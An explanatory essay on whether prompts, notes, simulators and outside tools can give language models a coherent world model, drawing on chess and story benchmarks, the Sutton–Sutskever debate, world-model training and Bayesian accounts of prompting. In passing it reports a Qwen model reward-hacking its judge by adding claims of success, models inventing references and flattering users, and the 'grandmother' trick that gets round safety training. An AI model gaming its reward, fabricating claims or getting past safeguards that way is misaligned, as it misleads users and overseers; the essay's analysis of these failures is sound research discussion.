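# Can prompts and outside tools give a language model a coherent picture of the world?

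## The question and the terms it needs

A world model is a representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to make predictions and choices. Chess players have one of the board, and drivers have one of the road. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting human text, and researchers disagree about whether this training gives them a world model or only teaches them patterns in the text. Unlike an animal, a language model does not have to survive its own mistakes, and some people see this as a disadvantage. Engineers also give these models outside aids, such as a description of the situation in the prompt, a file of notes, a simulator, or a program that checks each step. How far these aids can provide a coherent picture of the world is an open question, as is whether a model uses such a picture when it receives one.

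### Board vision

*On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* is an early statement of the problem by a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, whom other users call Marcello. The post first appeared on Facebook in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Marcello borrowed the term "board vision" from chess to mean the ability to model concretely the state of things and how one's actions might change it.

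He gave ChatGPT the names of two famous players, Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura, and the first move for each side, then let it write the rest of the game. The opening looks normal. At move 10 Black puts a bishop where a white pawn can take it, and for several moves neither side reacts. At move 14 Black illegally exposes his king to check by advancing a pawn that stood between it and a white bishop. ChatGPT continues the game anyway, to a draw at move 31.

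He also asked for a story in which a goose tries and fails to prevent the end of the world. Harold the goose flies to the edge of the world, where a great darkness consumes him, and the world ends. In the closing paragraph, those who heard his story will always remember his bravery, even though nobody is left to hear it.

Marcello called such output "hollow words which aren't backed by any picture of the world", except where the model can borrow a picture from patterns in its training text. By the same reasoning, he argued that asking a model to think step by step often helps because it steers the model towards the kind of writing in which people spell out the relevant facts. A bare list of chess moves leaves out the position, so the model has little to borrow. On this account, a prompt can already give a model part of a picture.

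His readers argued mostly about what would count as a remedy. One showed that ChatGPT could identify the contradiction in the goose story. Another replied that the prompt had included the fact that there was an error and which paragraph it was in, and that ChatGPT would just as readily invent an error in a story that had none. The same reader reported that, even with this much help, ChatGPT almost never found the first illegal move in a long chess game record.

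A third reader compared board vision to a whiteboard, arguing that people draw when a verbal description becomes too complex to follow. A model could similarly work in several passes, first building an explicit representation of the situation (a graph rather than an image) and then writing its text from both the prompt and the representation.

Others doubted that a player who needs an outside board has board vision at all. One commenter wanted a model that plays blind, holding the whole position internally, and dismissed scratch space as a notecard the model can peek at. A critic replied that people who play blindfold also write to a mental scratch space and go back over it, and that it is arbitrary to call a visualised board internal and a model's written notes external. Another commenter objected that masters of blindfold chess track the position perfectly at about a second and a half per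 move. The two sides were partly asking different questions, namely whether the model gets the position right with its notes and whether it can do so alone.

According to a late comment, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a sibling of the model behind ChatGPT, played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player, and made about five illegal moves out of 8,205. If this is right, the illegal move in the Kasparov game was a failing of one model in one setting, and learning from text does not by itself prevent a model from playing legal chess.

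### Inside the model and around it

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token, a task called next-token prediction. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a vast body of writing. Later rounds of training adjust the weights further to make its answers more useful. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they normally stay fixed while people use it.

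Any information specific to the task therefore has to come from the context, which is all the text the model can read at once: the prompt, the results of any tools, and the model's own earlier output. For each token in the context, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which combines information about that token and what came before it. If ChatGPT had a picture of the board at move 14, that picture had to be in the hidden states, since the context contained only moves. Working out the current situation from a sequence of changes is called state tracking.

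A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tools and stores its notes. The scaffold copies some of a memory file into the context, and the model cannot use the rest at that moment. The file does not change the model's weights.

### The same failures in newer models

Many recent models write out a long stretch of working before they answer, which their makers call reasoning or thinking. The working becomes part of the context, so the model can use it as notes. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in small worlds whose true state a program tracks exactly, tested the effect of thinking in chess with no board shown. In one task the model reads between 25 and 88 moves and must count the captured pieces. In another it reads at least forty moves and must give a legal next move. GPT-5.5 with thinking made no errors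 in about fifty questions of each type. Without thinking, it got 85.4% of the counts and 26.0% of the moves wrong. Part of this difference is due to token limits, since the thinking models had about 16,000 tokens for their working and the others had 256 for the entire answer. Making no errors on fifty questions is also consistent with a true error rate of a few per cent.

The pattern appears in more than one model. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models played against an opponent that moved at random. Instruction-following errors averaged 71.9% for models without reasoning and 24.4% for models with it.

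Familiarity matters as well. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models a complete text record of each position and asked for the best move. They drew 500 positions from well-known openings, made 500 by playing ten random moves a side, and made 500 more by scattering pieces over the board at random. The rules are the same in all of them. These are the shares of illegal moves with reasoning at its lowest setting:

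| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The Claude row overstates Claude's trouble with the board. Pleiss and colleagues counted badly written moves as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers and nearly half of its illegal moves. The decline still persisted when they scored the moves in a second notation. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning did much better but still broke the rules in more than 10% of the scattered positions, after using about 17,000 tokens on each. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and they did not test the later GPT-5.5. In all these trials, the model had the full position in its context, so having the facts was not enough to ensure legal moves.

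Stories have improved more clearly. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then had another model, o4-mini, search them for contradictions and quote the conflicting passages. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.520, and MiniMax-M1, the weakest of the large commercial and open models, averaged 3.447. For GPT-5, that is about one contradiction in every eleven stories, each many times longer than Harold's. The true figures may be higher because o4-mini may have missed some contradictions. Most of the errors found were about facts and the order of events, so they were failures of state tracking.

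### Hallucination, coherence and synchronisation

A model's false statements are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers in different fields define the term differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind HalluWorld, opens with an example. A model is given a text in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general questions would call it true.

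Their remedy is to treat hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that shows in the output, and to require anyone who uses the word to specify three things. The reference world, W, is the state of affairs against which a model's statements count as true or false. It comprises the possible states, the possible histories of the interaction, and the rules on how these may combine. The view, V, is the part of W that the model can observe. The conflict policy, P, is the rule for resolving contradictions between sources. Given W and P, a truth function assigns to each claim c that the model makes in response to an input x one of three values:

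T(x, c) = true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false.

Suppose an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, has to report where a program's configuration file is. The reference world is the computer's current file system. The view is whatever the terminal has printed, perhaps a partial directory listing and an old log that gives the file's former location. The conflict policy is that a current listing overrides an old log. If the agent reports the former location, its claim is false and it has hallucinated. If the listing is too short to show where the file is and the agent replies that it cannot tell, it has not hallucinated, even though the user still lacks the answer.

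The example also shows the difference between coherence and synchronisation, which are easy to confuse. A picture is coherent if it contains no contradictions and yields compatible answers however someone phrases the question. Harold's story is not coherent. A picture is synchronised if it keeps matching the actual state of the world or task as that state changes. An agent that always gives the old location, however the question is phrased, is coherent but not synchronised.

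HalluWorld tests synchronisation in isolation. A river carries objects along at a fixed rate, and a notice board lists where they were at the start. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to rely on the notice instead of computing where the objects had drifted. After nine steps, GPT-5.5 with thinking got 22.9% of the questions wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking got 5.0% wrong.

Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, as distinct from bad planning and from overconfidence that training rewarded. But their formal test covers only claims, and a bluff produces a false claim just as a mistaken picture does. They partly concede this, writing that a model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate through overconfidence, and that one with a poor picture could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Results on records of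 real terminal sessions support them. GPT-5.5 with thinking erred on at most 2.8% of the questions in each of four categories, but on 23.1% in the category that tests whether a model admits that the evidence is insufficient. Whether an answer is true or false is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents internally.

### What a tool does, and what may come of it

Prompts, notes, simulators and checkers all go by the name of tools or grounding, but they relieve the model of different work. An outside tool can do four things:

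- State facts. A description in the prompt, a retrieved document or a printed chess position adds information to the context. The model still has to read it correctly and work out what follows.
- Provide room for working. On a scratchpad the model writes intermediate results and reads them back. It makes every update itself, so an early slip stays in the record.
- Compute the next state. A simulator or chess program takes a position and a move and returns the new position, which spares the model the state tracking. What to do next remains the model's choice.
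- Block invalid steps. A verifier checks a proposed step against explicit rules and can reject it. It need not give any hint as to which of the valid steps is a good one.

Most scaffolds combine several of these. A terminal, for instance, runs a command, which computes the next state, then prints the result, which supplies a fact. In the definition's terms, Liu and colleagues class retrieval as a change to the view. They argue that it helps a lot when the reference world consists of documents, but barely at all when it is the changing state of a running program.

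Information given to a model can also increase its errors. When Liu and colleagues showed models a correct chessboard alongside a text record with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. Even accurate information may not help. In a puzzle about doors and keys, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate was 42.0% with a truthful notice of the rules and 28.4% without one, though o3 did somewhat better with the notice.

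A tool may improve a model's answers without improving its picture of the world. A model that proposed random chess moves until a verifier accepted one would play only legal moves, yet have no picture of the board. Most users want correct answers, and for many purposes those are enough, but they reflect the combined abilities of the model and the tool.

A stronger result is that the model's hidden states encode a coherent picture of the world. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the hidden states, such as which piece is on a given square of a game board. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. If the answer doesn't depend on it, the representation is inert.

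The strongest result is that the model relies on the picture in tasks for which nobody supplied the answer. Researchers can test this by altering the model's hidden states and checking whether its answer changes to match, or by posing a new kind of problem that can't be solved without the picture. A commenter on *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* proposed a test of the second kind. A small OpenAI model would be trained to imitate a chess program with commands that report what is on any square and whether a move is legal, and would then play without using those commands. The commenter expected the play to be weak but probably legal, and the method to be extremely inefficient, because the model would have to reconstruct the board for each token it wrote.

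## Does learning from text rather than from survival settle the question?

One argument would make experiments unnecessary. It holds that the way language models learn already rules out a coherent picture of the world, whatever anyone later puts in the prompt. It has five steps:

1. Animals with badly wrong expectations about their surroundings tend to die before they reproduce.
2. This pressure ties the world models of the survivors to reality.
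3. Text prediction rewards a language model for matching many authors, including mistaken ones, liars and novelists.
4. The model therefore holds many partial pictures of the world instead of one.
5. No prompt can therefore make it hold one.

The claims about dying animals (1) and text prediction (3) are empirical and hard to dispute. The link between survival and reality (2) is partly empirical, but it also assumes that the expectations that keep an animal alive are true. Researchers can test whether models hold many partial pictures (4), but this claim doesn't follow from the text having many authors, because one accurate picture of the world could be a good basis for predicting what different people will say about it. The conclusion (5) needs a further premise about the limits of prompts, which the argument lacks.

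Few people defend all five steps. The best-known critics of language models each defend some of them, and at least one critic rejects the conclusion.

### Survival and truth

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, compared animals with language models in *The space of minds* (November 2025). Animals evolved among rivals, in environments that demanded many skills and where "failing at any task means death". Language models are first trained to imitate text. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward in earlier attempts, then pushes them to guess what task they are facing and collect the reward. Companies also compare versions on large numbers of users and keep the ones that bring people back, which favours flattery. A model can be bad at many things and still do well under these pressures, so Karpathy expects its abilities to be more uneven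 than an animal's.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues emphasize action rather than death. They draw on active inference, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and the animal acts partly to make those predictions come true. An animal's model must therefore include the effects of its own movements. Someone who reaches for a cup and closes their hand on air learns that the model was wrong. Generative AI, they argue, learns passive models, which never have to control the results of an action. Living things intervene in ways that "constantly put their best models to the test", and Pezzulo and colleagues consider this essential to genuine understanding.

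If they are right, feedback from action is what matters, and an animal gets that many times a day without dying. Engineers can give a machine such feedback far more easily than an evolutionary history.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies that natural selection favours true perceptions. Suppose an animal can die from too little salt or too much, and its senses can register only two states. An animal that sees "a little" and "a lot" has a true but crude picture of the salt. One that sees "good for me" and "bad for me" cannot tell a dangerous shortage from a dangerous excess, but it eats better. In evolutionary simulations by Hoffman and his colleagues, animals of the second kind drove the first to extinction. He compares perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide the computer's inner workings.

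Hoffman's critics answer that his simulated animals face tasks that are too simple. The philosopher Manolo Martínez points out that the value of food depends on both how much there is and how hungry the animal is, so an animal that has to combine these factors needs an estimate of the amount of food itself. Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated creatures that used a single perceptual system for several unrelated goals, and found that selection favoured accurate perception. A stick, for example, can be firewood one day and a weapon the next, and a creature that sees only its value as firewood can't tell whether it would make a good weapon.

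Some supporters of active inference accept part of Hoffman's point. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2024) write in *Neural representation in active inference* that organisms use their models to act adaptively, not (or not only) to understand the world. Some of these models predict only the outcomes of actions, while others reconstruct the organism's surroundings.

The critics have the better of this exchange, I think it is fair to say, for animals as versatile as mammals.

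But in their reply, accuracy comes from the variety of an animal's goals, and text prediction is varied too. So death may matter less to the argument than its first step suggests.

### Many authors, one world

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models imitate people, who have a world model, without acquiring one themselves. He says a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can predict what a person would say. He also says they lack ground truth, because a model in a conversation gets no signal about what it should have said. An agent that predicts an event can watch what happens and find out that it was wrong.

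Patel objected that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said it would not be surprised by a different response, meaning that it would not change as a result. Patel then described models that start on a maths problem, write that their approach is wrong and begin again. Sutton was not persuaded, because nothing that happened in the world had changed the model.

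Much of Sutton's complaint is about synchronisation rather than coherence. A model with fixed weights cannot learn permanently from a surprise, but its picture of the world before the surprise may have been free of contradictions, and a scaffold can add the new fact to the context. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical reply on LessWrong, grants that continual learning from real interaction might be a better approach, but objects that Sutton does not use words with their usual meanings.

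Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known reply to the claim that text teaches only words. In *Sutton's View*, yuanxue quotes him as saying that good prediction requires a grasp of "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The next move in a chess record depends on where the pieces stand, and the next line of a computer's error log depends on what the computer did rather than what a person chose to write. The reply also covers mistakes and fiction. To predict how a believer in a flat earth will explain an eclipse, it helps to know both what causes eclipses and what the believer thinks. One picture of the world, together with a record of who gets what wrong, could be more compact than thousands of separate pictures.

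Sutskever's claim, however, is about predicting well, and a model can predict a lot of text from surface patterns. In the chess results of Pleiss and colleagues, performance got worse as the positions became less familiar, which suggests that models partly rely on such patterns. Sutskever's reply shows that training on text by many authors need not give a model many pictures of the world, but whether it does in practice has to be measured.

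People also get much of their knowledge second-hand. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and process the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error, which people share with squirrels. A language model learns by imitation without that underlying trial and error.

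David Manheim's post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starts from the mix of authors in the training text. Manheim accepts that a system can have several models of the world. A biologist who wants to know how a hormone will affect a patient, for example, uses rules of thumb about hormones rather than the physics of each molecule. But Manheim thinks coherence includes knowing which model to use and when, just as a physics student given five measurements in an exam question has to work out which to ignore.

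Manheim argues that language models also switch between models of the world, but like actors in improvised theatre, who change character as needed to keep the scene going. If a journal reference would fit, the language model produces a plausible one, whether or not the article exists. As an example of blurred fact and fiction, he showed GPT-3.5 answering a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books.

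A physicist commenting on the example found it unconvincing because GPT-3.5's answer was explicitly about the Harry Potter universe, and he would have answered in much the same way. He blamed false answers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If the judges prefer an attempted answer over "I don't know", the model learns to make things up. Manheim replied that he was not denying that there is a world model, but said "it's a bunch of fragments". He also conceded that part of the problem comes from generating one token at a time, since the model cannot go back and withdraw a claim that now needs a reference.

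An invented reference fits both explanations, since a bluff looks the same as a mistaken picture.

### From fragments to the limits of a prompt

Manheim's conclusion is more modest than the fifth step. He writes that fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected material, can greatly change which characters a model tends to play. A prompt can also steer the model towards one of them, at least initially, but he concludes that neither method can override all of the original training. His evidence is that users can get round a model's safety training by asking it to play somebody's grandmother.

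The grandmother trick shows that one prompt can undo what another sets up, so a picture supplied in a prompt may not last. But the trick works only because a few words of context have a large effect on what the model does, despite its training.

The fifth step also treats a system's origin as a limit on what people can later make of it. Karpathy draws a sharp contrast between animals and machines, but he doesn't treat origin as such a limit. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), he called language models ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" (quoted in lnebres, *speaking with ghosts*), and added that developers might fine-tune them further. Later that month he told Patel that it is possible to make them more animal-like over time and that people should be doing so (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

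Sutton is more pessimistic about starting from human text. He told Patel that it does not have to be bad in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and methods that learn from experience overtake them. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation could still help models learn from ground truth, just as fossil fuels did not lead civilisation to a dead end even though they are not renewable.

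Both men are talking about further training, not prompts. If retraining a model succeeded, it would refute the idea that a model's origin determines what it can become, but it wouldn't show how much a prompt can do alone.

### Training on consequences

The claim that language models learn from text rather than from consequences describes early models better than current ones. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems with known answers. According to a passage reproduced in Hsu (2025), this training takes up much of the computing power that laboratories had meant for text prediction, and accounts for most of the progress of 2025. Sutskever said in November 2025 that companies now spend more on reinforcement learning than on text prediction, though he said he was going by what people say on Twitter (*Highlights from Ilya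 Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

A reward for success does not directly teach a model what its actions do. Some researchers therefore train models to predict what an environment will return. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used five environments that work entirely in text. The model reads the history of a session and the agent's latest action, and must produce the environment's next response and say whether the task is complete. They first tested commercial models with a prompt alone, then with three worked examples in the prompt. They also trained two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded sessions, most of them generated by GPT-4o. These are the percentages of responses that matched the real ones exactly:

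| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

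Claude's results are relevant to Sutton's claim that language models cannot predict what will happen. The researchers did not train Claude on these environments, but it predicted more than half the responses in three of them word for word. Adding three examples to the prompt improved predictions considerably in the household, science and adventure worlds. Some of that gain probably came from learning how the environment phrases its responses, since exact-match scoring marks a correct prediction wrong if the wording differs. GPT-5's score in SciWorld rose from 13.1% to 49.4%, and three examples are unlikely to have taught it that much science.

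A simulator that is right at each step can still drift over a long session. To check for this, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside the trained model's simulated world, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when working in the real environment from the start. For the trained Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to invent search results. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratio measures only whether plans carry over to the real environment, and a plan can succeed even if the model got some details of the world wrong.

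The same model did worse with agents whose behaviour differed from GPT-4o's. The weaker GPT-4o-mini took actions that were rare in the training sessions, and its ratio in WebShop was only 0.16. In a separate SciWorld trial, training on sessions from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Variety in the training data mattered, much as variety of goals did for Berke's simulated creatures.

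*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) did this on a much larger scale, using more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones, websites and other software. The models first learned to continue the records, then to reason explicitly about what would come next, and finally to improve their predictions through reinforcement learning. In a test of 2,170 predictions, another model scored each one out of 100 by comparing it with the environment's real response. The larger Qwen model's score rose from 54.7 to 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3, and the smaller model's rose from 47.7 to 56.4. Search was the hardest area, with a best score of 37.8, because the web keeps changing.

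Practice at prediction also improved action, and this result matters more for the survival argument. The team used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict responses, with no tool use, then ran it as an agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. When its reasoning in a turn included an explicit forecast, the forecast was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

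One task was to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting messages. Before the extra training, the model predicted that the server would decide how to route a message before checking whether the recipient existed. It kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it predicted the correct order, added the addresses to the list of known recipients and solved the task. The team compared the trained model only with the version before the extra training, so some of the overall gain may come from extra reinforcement learning of any kind.

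Even training on consequences can reward the wrong thing. During the reinforcement stage, the judge was a language model, and the Qwen model learned to add phrases to its predictions saying that the operation had succeeded, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team added checks by ordinary programs and tightened the judge's instructions. Hoffman's point about animals also applies here. Training produces whatever the reward favours, and the reward favours truth only if the designers set it up that way.

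Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, combined action and prediction in one stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning records the environment's response to each action but trains the model only on its choice of action. They added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_RL + λ · L_WM, where λ = max(0, 1 − R̄/R_max).

L_RL is the usual loss for choosing actions, and L_WM is the error in predicting the environment's response. R̄ is the average reward over a group of attempts at the same task and R_max is the highest possible reward, so prediction counts for more when the model is doing badly. Words that are very hard for the model to predict count for less in L_WM, since many of them are random identifiers and product names. Adding L_WM to a standard algorithm raised the success rate of a model with 1.5 billion weights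 from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. The gains were smaller for a model of 7 billion weights, at three and four percentage points.

This is close to what Sutton asked for. The model acts, predicts what will happen, and changes when it is wrong. But it stops changing when training ends, and the worlds in these experiments are software. Pezzulo and colleagues could fairly reply that acting in a simulated kitchen is very different from having a body to keep alive. They would then be accepting that a model has tested some of the world, and disputing only how much.

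### Otto's notebook

The fifth step also assumes that a picture in the prompt is not really the model's own. Andy Clark, one of Pezzulo's co-authors, and David Chalmers questioned a similar assumption about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

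"The Extended Mind" gives four features of Otto's notebook that make it part of his mind, so not every written record counts. A model's memory file has some of these features more fully than others.

Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant. A model may consult its file more or less reliably than this, depending on the scaffold. If the software copies the entire file into the context at the start of every session, the model always has it, but a model that has to decide to open the file may act without reading it.

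Otto can also access the information easily. A short file already in the context meets this condition, but a long file that the model has to search meets it only if the search finds the right entry. Even with easy access to the text, a model may struggle to work out what follows from it, as the illegal chess moves showed.

Otto automatically accepts what he reads in the notebook, but models sometimes override supplied facts with what they learned in training. They can also make the opposite mistake, as in HalluWorld, where they relied on an outdated notice board. On this account, Otto's automatic acceptance makes a record part of his mind whether or not the record is true.

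Finally, the information is in Otto's notebook because he consciously accepted it at some point in the past. Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition is necessary. A note that the model wrote after working something out in an earlier session loosely meets it, if we leave consciousness aside. A note from a user or developer does not, and strictly speaking, neither does a file that a new version of a model inherits from an old one, which is more like finding somebody else's notebook.

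A short file of the model's own notes, which the scaffold always loads and the model reliably accepts, can therefore reasonably be counted as part of the combined system's memory. Being stored outside the weights doesn't disqualify it. But Otto already has a largely coherent picture of the world, and his notebook fills a gap in it by supplying an address. He knows what streets and museums are, and he would be puzzled to find two different addresses for the same building. It is harder for a memory file to supply the coherence itself, because the file can contain contradictions too, and something has to detect them.

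## What can be proved about prompts, scratchpads and outside memory

The argument from survival depended on a premise about the limits of prompts. Researchers have proved several such limits, as well as some surprising capabilities of prompts, scratchpads and outside memory. Their proofs are about ideal predictors, networks with convenient weights, or agents in small, fully visible worlds, so the significance of each result depends heavily on its assumptions.

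### A prompt as evidence

Suppose that the training text comes from many sources, such as encyclopaedias, novels and forum posts. An ideal predictor begins by giving each source a probability, called its prior, which matches that source's share of the text. As it reads, it applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the sources that were likely to produce the words so far and lowers the rest. Its prediction of the next token is the average of what the sources would write, weighted by these updated probabilities:

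P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(next token | text so far, s) · P(s | text so far),

where s runs over the sources.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why ordinary training pushes a network towards this behaviour. The amount by which the network's average prediction error exceeds the lowest achievable error measures how far its predictions are from those of the weighted mixture, and it is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. A sufficiently flexible network trained all the way to the optimum must therefore predict as if it applied Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed the rule into it. On this account, a prompt is more evidence about which source produced the text.

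Suppose 20% of the text on some subject comes from an accurate source and 80% from fiction. The prompt contains a cue, perhaps a dry technical phrase, that is ten times as likely to appear in the accurate source as in the fiction. The odds that the source is accurate start at 1 to 4. The cue raises them to 10 to 4, a probability of 0.71. A second cue of the same strength raises them to 100 to 4, a probability of 0.96. A source with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, because cues only multiply the odds.

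The second cue has this effect only if it is independent of the first. An author who writes one technical phrase will probably write another, so the second is weaker evidence. Similarly, telling a model five times to be accurate provides less evidence than five separate cues would. A later cue can also lower the probability, from 0.96 to 0.71 if the phrase is ten times more likely in fiction. This is one way to understand how a request to play somebody's grandmother undoes earlier instructions.

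If software draws each token using the formula's probabilities, the finished text has the same distribution as if the software had picked one source at the start and drawn the whole text from it, because the predictor's own first words act as cues for the rest. After one cue, about 71% of answers would be accurate throughout and 29% would be fiction throughout. An ideal predictor would therefore keep to one story within an answer, provided its sources do, but might give a different one if someone asked again. Manheim's comparison to an improvising actor fits fairly well, except that this actor would stay in character throughout an answer.

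Real models are not ideal predictors. Genewein and colleagues attribute the difference to limited data, limited networks, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs, but they expect it to shrink as models improve.

### Two coins

Genewein and colleagues also worked out when a prompt can make an ideal predictor as good as possible at a new task. A long enough prompt will always succeed if the task is a single source that the predictor already gives some probability, because the evidence eventually rules out every other source. They found two kinds of task for which prompting can fail.

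Researchers trained small networks to predict coin flips, giving each sequence of 100 flips a coin whose chance of heads was drawn at random from between 0 and 1. They then looked for a short prefix that would prepare the network for one of two new situations. In the first, every coin lands heads 20% of the time. The second mixes two sources, with half of the coins landing heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%.

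A prefix could prepare the networks for the single coin but not for the pair. After any run of flips, the predictor's probability distribution for the coin's chance of heads has one peak, near the share of heads so far, and the peak narrows as the run gets longer. So no run of flips can produce the two peaks, at 20% and 80%, that the pair requires. Changing the weights solved the problem. In theory, starting from a different distribution also works, because a predictor that allows only those two kinds of coin from the start can keep giving substantial probability to both.

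The best prefixes Genewein and colleagues found were soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the network in place of tokens and tuned by the same methods as weights. A soft prompt six positions long was optimal for the single coin, while an exhaustive search found no optimal sequence of heads and tails of that length. But soft prompts also failed for the pair of coins, even at 25 positions. These networks had one layer and were trained only on coin flips, so we can infer little about large language models from the exact lengths.

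The other difficult case is a task with a prior of zero that requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture. A coin that lands heads 37.2% of the time would not count, even if that exact coin never came up in training, because the network learned about coins in general. Genewein and colleagues admit that for the largest models it is hard to say what is new enough, because nobody knows exactly what mixture their training text amounts to.

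### Rules the model has never seen

People often invent a game, explain it to a language model and then play it. No author in the training text wrote about that game, so its prior might seem to be zero.

But many documents state rules and then show people following them, such as board game manuals, legal judgments, programming tutorials and exam papers. A model can learn the general procedure of reading and applying rules. That procedure has a prior well above zero, and the prompt only has to supply the rules.

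Genewein and colleagues prove something similar for an ideal predictor. If the predictor's mixture includes sources that treat the opening text as a computer program, a prompt containing the right program can make it predict any distribution such a program can describe, including the pair of coins. They call the construction artificial. But human writing contains many instructions followed by results, so I think a looser version of the result applies to language models. That would explain why someone can tell a model that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, which a run of flips cannot express.

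An even more general predictor, the Solomonoff mixture, gives some probability to every pattern that a computer can generate. A prompt can bring it as close as one likes to any such pattern, but the prompt may have to be very long, and longer for a closer match. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

The conclusion of the survival argument therefore does not follow from the Bayesian account. Accurate writing makes up a substantial part of the training text, so its prior is not zero, and a prompt can favour it. A prompt can also describe a situation that no author has described. It remains uncertain how well a particular model learned the procedure for working out what follows from a description. The illegal moves on boards with scattered pieces suggest that a model's grasp of a procedure can depend on whether the case is familiar.

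### What a prefix does inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on information from earlier tokens by assigning each one a weight and adding up their contributions in proportion. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) asked what text placed at the start of the input can change about this process.

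Petrov and colleagues proved that prefix-tuning, which inserts freely chosen numbers in every layer, cannot change the relative attention that a token in the user's question gives to the question's words, though full retraining can. Suppose the token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. A prefix that attracts half of the attention reduces these to 30% and 20%, but the ratio is still three to two. The prefix also adds something of its own to the layer's output, in a direction that doesn't depend on the question. Because prefix-tuning is more powerful than any prompt made of words, these limits apply to ordinary prompts too.

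They concluded that a prompt can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but cannot teach it a task that requires new patterns of attention. In their experiments, retraining taught the model such a task by adjusting no more numbers than the prefix contained, so the prefix's size does not explain why it failed.

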